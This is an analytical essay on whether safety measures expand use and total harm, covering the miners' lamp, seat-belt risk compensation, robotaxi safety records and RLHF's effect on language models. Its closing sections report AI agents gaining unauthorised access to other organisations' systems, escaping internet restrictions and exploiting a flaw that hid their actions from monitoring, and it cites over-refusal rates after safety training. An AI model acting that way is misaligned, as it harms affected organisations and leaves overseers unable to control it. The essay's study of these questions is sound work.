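No one can divide the deaths after 1815 exactly among these causes. Flame passing through the gauze probably caused a small share in the north-east, where managers knew about the danger. Bad ventilation probably contributed to far more, since it let gas build up that either a candle or a lamp could ignite. The lamp contributed mostly indirectly, by making gassy seams worth working and giving owners a cheap alternative to new shafts.

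### Growth in use and risk compensation

The reopening of Walker colliery was growth in use, which increases *U*. If an owner spent less on ventilation because the miners had lamps, that was risk compensation, which raises *h* again. The two effects can occur together, but showing each one requires different evidence.

Suppose a device cuts a driver's chance of dying in any given crash by 40 per cent, and the driver responds by driving faster and crashing 25 per cent more often. The driver's overall risk of death is 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 of what it was, so the device still helps the driver, though less than its designers expected. A pedestrian gets no protection from the device and faces 25 per cent more crashes. Economists therefore look for evidence of risk compensation in the deaths of people outside the car.

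Sam Peltzman, whose study of drug approval used a similar method, published the best-known test in 1975. From the mid-1960s American cars had to have seat belts, steering columns that collapsed in a crash, and other safety equipment. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without this equipment. Peltzman fitted an equation to the death rates of 1947 to 1965, based on factors such as income, speed, drinking and the number of young drivers, and used it to predict the rates for 1966 to 1972 without the equipment. The actual rates were close to his predictions, and he concluded that drivers had offset virtually all of the benefit.

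In Peltzman's data over time, fewer car occupants and more pedestrians died than he had predicted, as risk compensation would imply. But his comparison of different states didn't show the same pattern. His result also depends on a forecast from a few years of data. In 1984 John Graham and Steven Garber reworked his analysis and found that reasonable changes to his equation implied that the rules had saved lives.

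Seat belt laws allowed a better test, because American states introduced them in different years. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav published a study of all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. People may wear belts more where roads are dangerous, which would make belts look harmful, so Cohen and Einav focused on changes in belt use caused by the laws. Use rose by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 points where they needed another reason to stop the car.

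They estimated that a 10 per cent increase in belt use, for example from 50 to 55 per cent, cut deaths among people in cars by about 1.3 per cent. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did not rise significantly. The benefit was smaller than the government had estimated, but not necessarily because people drove more dangerously. Careful drivers may have been the first to obey the law, and they were less likely to crash anyway.

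Other studies have found some risk compensation. In a 1988 go-kart experiment, Frederick Streff and Scott Geller found that people who drove first without a belt sped up when they put one on, although people who wore a belt from the start drove no faster than those without one. Andrew Harvey and James Durbin estimated that after Britain made wearing front-seat belts compulsory in 1983, deaths fell by about 18 per cent among drivers and 25 per cent among front-seat passengers, but rose by about 8 per cent among pedestrians and 13 per cent among cyclists. Britain also introduced a new breath test for drivers that year, which makes the effect of belts harder to isolate.

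The evidence therefore suggests that seat belts save many more lives inside cars than are lost through risk compensation, but their effect on people outside is less certain. Peltzman's study and Cohen and Einav's study both examined death rates for a given amount of driving, so neither shows whether safer cars led people to drive more.

### When is more harm worth it?

An increase in total harm can still leave people better off if they value the extra use enough. Suppose people make 100 trips, each worth $10 to the traveller, with an expected harm of $2 per trip. The total benefit is $1,000 and the total harm is $200, which leaves a gain of $800. A safety measure then cuts the harm to 80 cents a trip, and people make 200 more trips. The extra trips are probably less valuable, since people didn't make them before, so suppose each is worth $5. Total harm rises to $240, but the total benefit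 rises to $2,000, which leaves a gain of $1,760.

If travellers understand the risk and bear it themselves, this is a good defence of the measure. Stopping the extra trips would prevent some injuries, but it would also deprive travellers of trips they had reasonably decided were worth the danger. The defence is weaker if the harm is irreversible, because people can't correct a mistaken judgement of the risk.

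Miners received wages, and households and factories got more coal, but the mine owners took the profits and decided how much to spend on ventilation. According to an 1825 pamphlet on the pitmen's grievances, the safety lamp had helped owners and injured the men, who had to work in hot, badly ventilated places. Adult miners signed yearly contracts, but they had few other ways to earn a living in a mining district.

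Children could hardly have consented. The Spectator reports that in 1826 a boy of eight left a ventilation door open at Jarrow colliery and 34 people died in the explosion that followed. When another explosion killed 95 men and boys at Haswell in 1844, the jury found it was an accident, which according to James meant the owners did not have to compensate the families.

The defence is weakest for external harm. Suppose the 80 cents of harm in the earlier example falls on pedestrians. A driver will still make a trip worth only 50 cents to the driver, because someone else bears the harm. Each such trip leaves people 30 cents worse off overall. Even when the drivers' gains are larger than the pedestrians' losses, the pedestrians haven't agreed to the exchange and may get nothing from it. Some critics of alignment research similarly object that it speeds up the use of risky AI.

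A measure that protects only the people inside a car doesn't reduce the harm per mile to pedestrians (*r* is zero for them), so any extra driving it causes increases the harm they suffer. Lower speed limits or better brakes reduce the danger to both groups, so traffic can grow somewhat before pedestrians are worse off. Making drivers pay for the injuries they cause would discourage trips worth less than the harm they do.

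## Did safety records decide which driverless car companies grew?

Driverless taxis put pedestrians at risk as well as passengers, and several companies with very different safety records have run them in the same American cities. This makes them the closest thing to a completed test of whether safety helps an AI product spread. Uber and Cruise closed their programmes after their cars hit pedestrians. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has grown to more than a dozen cities. Tesla has sold driving software in millions of cars, with far less public evidence that the software is safe.

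### Uber and Cruise

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write that two notorious crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes responsible. That claim is broadly right for Cruise but too simple for Uber.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and relied on a backup driver, who was looking at her phone. The board blamed the driver's inattention, Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's lack of oversight, but did not accuse Uber of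 hiding evidence.

Arizona suspended Uber's testing within days of the crash, and the company did not return to public roads for nine months, until that December in Pittsburgh. It also lost much public goodwill. Yet in April 2019, about a year after the crash, Toyota, its supplier Denso and the investment company SoftBank agreed to put $1 billion into the programme, valuing it at $7.25 billion. Uber sold the programme to a rival, Aurora, in December 2020, when the pandemic had badly damaged Uber's taxi business.

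Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, fell much faster. In August 2023 California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying its cars were unsafe and it had misrepresented safety information. Officials said Cruise had first shown them video only up to the initial stop. Cruise disputed this. A law firm it hired found that its staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection but had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise's first report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, also left out the dragging.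 In 2024 Cruise accepted a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA and, in a separate criminal case, admitted filing a false report.

Cruise stopped all driverless operations that October, recalled 950 cars and cut about a quarter of its staff. GM ended its funding for robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and cited the cost of expansion and growing competition.

Waymo had received the same permission in the same city on the same day, and it kept operating. The backlash therefore fell on one company rather than the whole industry, as it had with the maker of the Comet airliner. It's less clear whether Cruise lost its permits because its cars were dangerous or because the company was evasive. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found a higher early crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo in San Francisco, but it covered only about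 750,000 Cruise miles and a million Waymo miles. Cruise might have faced a shorter suspension if it had been more candid, since regulators need to believe what a company tells them about its repairs.

### What Waymo's figures count

In July 2026 several publications reported that Waymo's cars had driven over 220 million miles with 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers. Reason's *The People Fighting Technology That Could Save Thousands of Lives* took the figures from a blog post by the economist Alex Tabarrok. The original source is a June announcement by Waymo (2026), which covers miles driven to the end of March.

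Waymo (2026) updated the figures on 24 September. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June, and the reduction in serious crashes had reached 95 per cent.

To estimate how often human drivers would have crashed, Waymo uses police-reported crashes and total traffic in the same counties. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles, and gives more weight to the districts where they drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and counts every vehicle involved, since a collision between two human drivers is a crash for both. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, but doesn't adjust the rate for serious injuries.

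| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| *Injury crashes by type:* | | | |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

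The totals in the first two rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. By those totals, the 95 per cent figure is based on only three crashes. If we treat the human rate as exactly known, a count of three is compatible with a true reduction of between about 85 and 99 per cent. The range for all injury crashes is much narrower, about 79 to 85 per cent.

An earlier edition of Waymo's figures gave 47 fewer serious crashes, which also implies three against an expected 50. The improvement from 94 to 95 per cent therefore came from another 50 million miles that added no serious crashes to the count. The count could still change, because Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports, some of which arrive late.

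Waymo can't yet show that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers, a fleet would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If Waymo had been involved in only two, luck could still be the reason, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time.

### Who has checked them

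Waymo's method and earlier results have been peer-reviewed. Its researchers published a comparison at 7.1 million miles in 2024, and *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million. The figures for 220 and 271 million miles are Waymo's own updates and are not peer-reviewed, though Reason and other outlets describe Waymo's analyses that way. Waymo does publish the data that others would need to reproduce these figures.

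The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. Teoh and colleagues started with 977 incidents that driverless car companies reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. Many were trivial, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers read the descriptions and counted an incident as a crash if a reasonable person would have called the police. They also counted doubtful cases as crashes.

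That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent). For crashes with a known injury, it was 81 per cent lower (68 to 89 per cent). Crashes with cyclists were too few to show whether Waymo did better or worse.

The study is a preprint, its judgements about each crash are subjective, and it depends on Waymo's own mileage figures. Two of its authors had worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for this kind of research. Nearly half of the crashed Waymos were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. But an empty car can still hit a pedestrian, and the reduction in crashes of all severities doesn't depend on whether anyone was inside.

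Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles. The study found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison was limited to recent cars with modern safety features.

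The size of the benefit depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's figure reflects the busy districts where its cars drive and allows for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues' figure covers a region that includes Oakland and doesn't allow for unreported crashes. Adjusting for them raises the regional rate to about 1.9. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 64 per cent below that, compared with 90 per cent below the human rate Waymo uses. Waymo's cars are very probably safer than the average human driver on these streets, but it is much less certain that they are ten times safer.

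### Tesla

Most Teslas use driver-assistance software that requires a person to watch the road, so the company doesn't need a driverless permit to sell it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars in the United States because NHTSA had concluded that its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. The agency later linked foreseeable misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes. In 2025 it began examining why Tesla had filed some crash reports months late, which Tesla blamed on a fault in its data collection.

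Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. Electrek notes that Tesla releases its own safety numbers but doesn't submit them to independent scrutiny. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for any of its competitors.

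Investors didn't wait for Tesla to establish a safety record for its robotaxis. They valued the company at over $1 trillion at the end of 2025, partly because they expected the robotaxis to succeed. Waymo hasn't always been open, and in 2022 it went to court to keep parts of its Californian permit application secret.

### Did safety make Waymo grow?

Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco rose from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. In September 2026 Waymo added Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), though Herger (2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*) counts 13 metropolitan areas. In October it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

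The most reliable count of rides is for California, where companies report to the state. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Herger's headline figure of 4 million a month for the whole country is much less certain. Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city, but a recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles.

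Safety is only one possible reason for this growth:

- Google, and later Alphabet, had funded the project since 2009, long before it had a safety record to show. In 2020 Waymo's driverless cars covered only 74,000 miles in Phoenix. Waymo raised another $16 billion in February 2026, reportedly most of it from Alphabet, and the record may have helped to persuade the outside investors who joined in.
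- Waymo had a technical lead. Software that predicts traffic well makes a car both safer and more useful, so good engineering could have produced the safety record and the growth separately.
- Waymo maps streets in detail before it carries passengers there. This probably makes its cars safer, but it also takes money that smaller rivals don't have.
- State laws differ. Texas required no state permit when Waymo and Tesla opened in Austin, while California required several.
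- Cruise's closure removed Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco.

Cruise had more than $10 billion, so money wasn't enough on its own. The comparison with Cruise suggests that a company needs to avoid shocking injuries, and be honest about any that happen, to keep its permission to operate. The evidence that safety helps companies by preventing backlash is better here than in most of the historical cases. There is less evidence that it helps by earning buyers' trust, because the number of rides doesn't show how many passengers chose Waymo for its safety rather than for the price, the novelty or having no driver to talk to.

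Waymo has had safety problems too. It issued a recall in December 2025 after its cars passed stopped school buses, and one of its cars later hit a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that floods had forced Waymo to suspend service in Atlanta. CBT News reports that Waymo kept entering new cities despite several recalls and federal scrutiny. Extensive favourable data may have helped Waymo survive these incidents, but none of them was as severe as Cruise's.

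### How safe is safe enough?

Some opposition has little to do with crashes. Reason cites a count by Brian Chau, who runs a technology policy group, in which labour unions make up 78 per cent of the organisations opposing driverless vehicles and account for nearly 70 per cent of the money spent. Chau admits his measures are imperfect. More than 4 million Americans drive for a living, and a lower crash rate doesn't ease their fear of losing their jobs. If anything, it makes the cars a more serious threat to them. In February 2026 New York's governor withdrew a plan to allow robotaxis outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature.

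Others accept that the cars are safer than human drivers but think this is too low a standard. In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, Marco Conner of Families for Safe Streets, a group that represents crash victims, proposes that driverless cars should be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and no worse in any conditions where they are allowed to operate. He wants regulators to certify them in stages, as they do aircraft, and to suspend companies for repeated violations such as passing school buses, even if nobody is hurt and the violations don't appear in crash statistics.

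Whether Waymo passes the first test depends on which crashes we count. By its own figures, it has about 19 times fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but only 5.6 times fewer crashes with any injury. The second test is harder to apply, because dividing the data by city, weather and type of road leaves few crashes in each group. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but the data covered so few Waymo miles that the difference could easily be due to chance.

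Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study to support a lower safety threshold. RAND modelled different release dates and found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. Early crashes could undo that advantage if they led to bans that delayed the better cars.

A safer car could also increase traffic. Waymo says its service could raise the total number of crashes only if it increased overall driving by more than 80 per cent, but this arithmetic is wrong. A car with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile would have to drive about 5.6 times as far as the human driver it replaced to have as many injury crashes. Any driving that doesn't replace a human driver's adds some risk.

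Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles carried no passenger, so taking someone ten miles requires almost twenty miles of driving. Replacing a drive with a Waymo ride still cuts injury crashes by nearly two-thirds, but replacing a train trip with one adds traffic and puts people along the route in some danger.

### Why people could measure safety here

Crashes happen often enough to provide evidence about safety. In March 2026 Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and nearly one serious crash, at the rates in Waymo's data. At the rate in the IIHS data, a fatal crash would happen only about once every 11 weeks, so evidence on deaths takes much longer to collect.

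Researchers also had a human baseline, because police had recorded crashes for decades and governments had estimated how far people drove. Frontier AI has no comparable baseline. Even for driverless cars, the baseline is useful only if companies disclose their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without mileage, but a company's cars can have a reassuring mix and still crash too often. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require every company to report its miles by month and place, which would let researchers test Waymo's competitors in the same way.

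## Has safety work made language models more capable or more widely used?

Researchers have measured how safety training changes the other abilities of language models, the AI systems that write text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some companies that sell these models also publish their revenue. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for language models, but these figures give a rough check on the five mechanisms, starting with whether safety work has lifted a limit on what models can do.

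### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a model with only this training continues a text instead of following instructions. For example, when researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced more requests for stories. This was a reasonable prediction, because a list of writing exercises might well continue that way, but it was useless to someone who wanted the story.

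OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which did write a story about the frog. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to a wide range of requests. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 requests.
2. For about 33,000 requests, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these rankings.
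3. The first model then practised on about 31,000 requests. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

If the reward model scores one answer *d* points above another, it predicts that a contractor will prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability:

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance, and a lead of two points gives an 88 per cent chance.

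The reward model only imitates the contractors' judgement, so the first model can learn to give answers that score well but that people would dislike. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score:

*β* × log(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model now gives this answer, *q* is the probability that it would have given the same answer after step 1, and *β* scales the penalty. The penalty grows as the model moves away from what it learned from the contractors' own answers.

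Developers have since scaled up the process. According to *From Tokens To Agents*, modern systems often learn to follow instructions from millions of examples, some written by other models.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

A model's size is usually measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when the researchers added examples of good answers to GPT-3's prompt. Contractors who had not helped to train InstructGPT had similar preferences.

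The extra training also took little computing. Steps 1 and 3 used less than 2 per cent of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, not counting experiments or the contractors' pay. GPT-3 could already write a story or summarise an article, but RLHF made it do so much more reliably on request, and in that sense lifted a limit on what people could do with the model.

InstructGPT is weaker evidence about preventing harm. During training, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm, and InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions too. When the prompt asked for respectful answers, it produced about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that request it was no less toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic text it was much more toxic than GPT-3. But it was more truthful. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text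 supplied, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Most of the improvement therefore came from following instructions and making things up less often, not from refusing dangerous requests.

RLHF also lowered the model's scores on tests of reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into step 3. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on the common-sense test but still scored lower on reading comprehension and translation.

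OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it in November 2022. It gained about 100 million users in roughly two months, while GPT-3, available to software developers since 2020, had never attracted a comparable audience. ChatGPT was also free and had a simple chat window, so its success doesn't show how much RLHF contributed. RLHF probably did help, because few people would have kept using a chatbot that responded to their requests by writing more requests instead of answering them.

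No law required OpenAI or its competitors to use RLHF. They adopted it because it made their products better, just as Otis's customers bought elevators with a safety catch before any law required one. RLHF is therefore evidence that safety work can be commercially worthwhile, but not that requirements speed up adoption.

### Is the alignment tax negative?

AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, an early 2025 essay for American policymakers, generalises from RLHF to argue that alignment often makes models better, so a country or company that invests in it gains an advantage over its competitors. As examples, the essay lists ten papers whose techniques improved performance. In one, researchers trained a model to criticise wrong solutions to maths problems instead of copying right ones, and it matched models trained on far more data.

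The list has two weaknesses. AE Studio, which does alignment research and wants governments to fund more of it, picked successful techniques, so the list doesn't show how often alignment work reduces performance. Several of the papers are also about getting more correct answers in maths or planning, which a company would want even if it didn't care about safety.

One of the ten papers is about reducing a loss of capability. It found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions, and that the best remedy was to average a model's parameters from before and after RLHF. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a slight loss remained even after averaging.

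The essay also uses the F-16 fighter as a historical analogy. Military leaders at first dismissed its light design as naïve, but air forces around the world later bought it. The designers kept the aircraft light to make it better in combat, not safer, so the F-16 shows only that an unpopular constraint can prove useful.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Jan Leike, who helped to lead the InstructGPT project, distinguishes three kinds of alignment tax:

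- *Performance tax* is the ability that a model loses through alignment. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computing needed to make up the loss. If an aligned model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match an unaligned one, the tax is 100 per cent.
- *Development tax* is the cost of staff, contractors and computing. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20 per cent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop.
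- *Time-to-deployment tax* is the delay before release. It was about nine months for GPT-3, but OpenAI later cut it to about three by reusing data and code.

A technique can improve performance and still take time and money, as RLHF did for InstructGPT. Leike adds that the development cost hardly depends on the model's size, so it is a smaller burden on companies with very large models. He also expects today's methods to stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to check, which could lengthen the delays again.

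A technique that improves performance can still be a poor investment for a company if spending the same money directly on performance would have achieved more. A company could also ask its contractors to reward only helpfulness, which would keep the commercial benefit of RLHF but lose much of the protection against misuse.

Some critics argue that RLHF makes AI more dangerous overall. Contractors can reward only what they can see, so RLHF may remove visible faults and leave hidden ones. The model then looks safer than it is, so companies sell it more widely. As with the miners' lamp, total harm could rise even if each use became safer. Supporters reply that companies would have built powerful models anyway, and that without RLHF these models would help anyone who asked how to make a weapon.

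The two sides mainly disagree about what would have happened without RLHF. RLHF has probably reduced harm if powerful models would have reached just as many people without it, but the critics' argument is much stronger if it brought mass use forward by several years. ChatGPT's success suggests that RLHF did speed up commercial use, but it doesn't show by how much.

### What does it cost to teach a model to refuse?

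InstructGPT's training mostly rewarded helpfulness, so it provides little evidence about how much ability a model loses when it is taught to refuse harmful requests. Newer studies measure the loss in reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. Some researchers call this loss the "safety tax".

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one version, each refusal followed a short, fixed line of reasoning. This training cut the share of harmful answers from 60 per cent to less than 1 per cent, but nearly halved the model's accuracy in maths and science. In the other, each refusal followed a long chain of reasoning. The model lost only 7 percentage points of accuracy, but still gave harmful answers 31 per cent of the time.

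Much of the danger came from training the model to reason. Before that training, the model gave harmful answers to only 17 per cent of the questions. A company that adds reasoning and then safety training is therefore partly restoring safety that the model had lost.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the safety training examples themselves caused much of the loss in accuracy. Other models or people usually write these examples, so a model that learns to copy them may move away from its own way of reasoning. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, the researchers had the model rewrite each example in its own words before training on it. The model kept much more of its accuracy than when it trained on the original examples, and was almost as safe.

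Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to eliminate the tax. At each step of training, they calculate one change to the model's parameters that would improve safety, *s*, and another that would improve reasoning, *g*. If the two conflict, they remove the part of *s* that works against *g*:

*s*′ = *s* − (*s*·*g* / |*g*|²) *g*

If a safety change would move the model three units in a direction that doesn't affect reasoning and one unit directly against reasoning, the method keeps only the three units.

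The table shows average scores on reasoning and knowledge tests before and after safety training. The studies used different tests, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Parameters | Safety training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Short refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Refusals with long reasoning | 63.4 | 56.3 |
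| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | Short refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | Short refusals in the model's own words | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | Removing conflicts with reasoning | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | 14 billion | Removing conflicts with reasoning | 73.4 | 73.8 |

The small rise in the last row doesn't show that safety training improved reasoning, because Sun and colleagues' model, unlike the original, also had training on maths and programming problems. When they applied the method to a model with 671 billion parameters, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

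These scores also leave out how often the model refuses harmless requests. Before safety training, the model that Sun and colleagues tested refused about 5 per cent of harmless requests that look harmful, and afterwards it refused 48 per cent. Adding harmless requests to the training reduced this to 22 per cent, though the model's safety scores also fell slightly. Most everyday requests look less suspicious than these, so ordinary users would get fewer refusals, but a nurse who asks about overdoses might get many.

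All three studies used openly available models, and large AI companies may have better methods. The results still suggest that crude training, not an unavoidable conflict between safety and reasoning, caused much of the early loss. They provide no evidence that teaching a model to refuse improves its other abilities.

### Do firms buy safer models?

A business can test whether a model writes good code, but it can't easily tell whether the model will do something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks. Proof of safety could therefore attract customers, as the Underwriters Laboratories label did for electrical goods.

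Anthropic is a useful example because it has long presented itself as putting safety first. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year (Asianet Newsable, *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge*, 2026).

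These sales don't show that customers were paying for safety. In its filings for a public share offering, Anthropic attributed its growth to demand for its Claude models, wider business use, and new products for complex work, such as the programming tool Claude Code. Its models were also among the most capable on the market, so a firm with no interest in safety had good reasons to buy them.

AE Studio predicts that aligned AI will have a competitive advantage once its reliability has real commercial value. Brundage and colleagues argue that a lack of outside scrutiny already discourages firms from using AI where mistakes would have serious consequences. Their argument is plausible for hospitals and banks, but Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while no AI company had undergone the kind of audit they propose. As with steamboats before 1852, a lack of proof of safety doesn't seem to have deterred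 most customers.

A better test would be to offer the same model to similar firms, but include an independent audit for only some of them. If the firms with the audit bought more, or used the model for riskier work, safety would be the likely reason. Surveying managers about whether they value safety would give much weaker evidence, because few would say no.

### Audits and insurance

An audit is more useful to buyers and insurers if they know how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a common standard with four levels. Level 1 matches the best outside checks available in January 2026. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would see more confidential information and examine the whole company instead of one model. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

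Most outside checks at the time relied on public information and products. Companies that gave outsiders more access usually did so under private contracts, and could influence when the outsiders did the work, what they examined and what they published.

AI audits also go out of date faster than boiler inspections, because a company can change its model or the surrounding software within days. Brundage and colleagues want continuous monitoring, with new reviews after serious incidents and major releases. They also worry that companies pay their own auditors, as boat owners paid the steamboat inspectors of 1838. They suggest that a separate body oversee the auditors and that researchers look for other ways to pay them.

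In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported that their pilot review of OpenAI had found several weaknesses in its internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one weakness could have let AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Customers could not have found these problems themselves. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not verified this, so customers still had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

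Insurance could give companies a reason to pay for such checks. If a business policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may have to pay for harm it didn't price in, and a careful company pays no less for its policy than a careless one. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide on these requests quickly, whether or not they grant them, and to buy frontier AI only from companies whose insurance explicitly covers AI risks.

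Excluding AI from ordinary insurance policies could slow its adoption, because cautious firms may not want to use a product their insurance doesn't cover. It could also create a market for separate AI policies. Companies that sold them would have the same reason as the boiler insurers to inspect before offering cover.

Contributors to the proposal include two people from the AI Underwriting Company and one from UL Solutions, which grew out of Underwriters Laboratories. They bring relevant experience, but their employers could profit if audits became common. For now the idea rests mainly on the success of insurers in other industries, since there is little evidence that AI insurance has changed what developers do.

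### Did the incidents of 2026 cause a backlash?

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. After the first major case, in July, OpenAI began a broad review of its agents' actions. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. These incidents support the critics' concern about hidden failures, though they don't show that RLHF was the cause.

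Anthropic (2026) announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI then blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that OpenAI had not known about, and OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October.

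This pause in training lasted at most 11 days, since *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) dates the incident to 20 September. A pause that short could slightly delay a later model, but it would hardly change how fast AI spreads.

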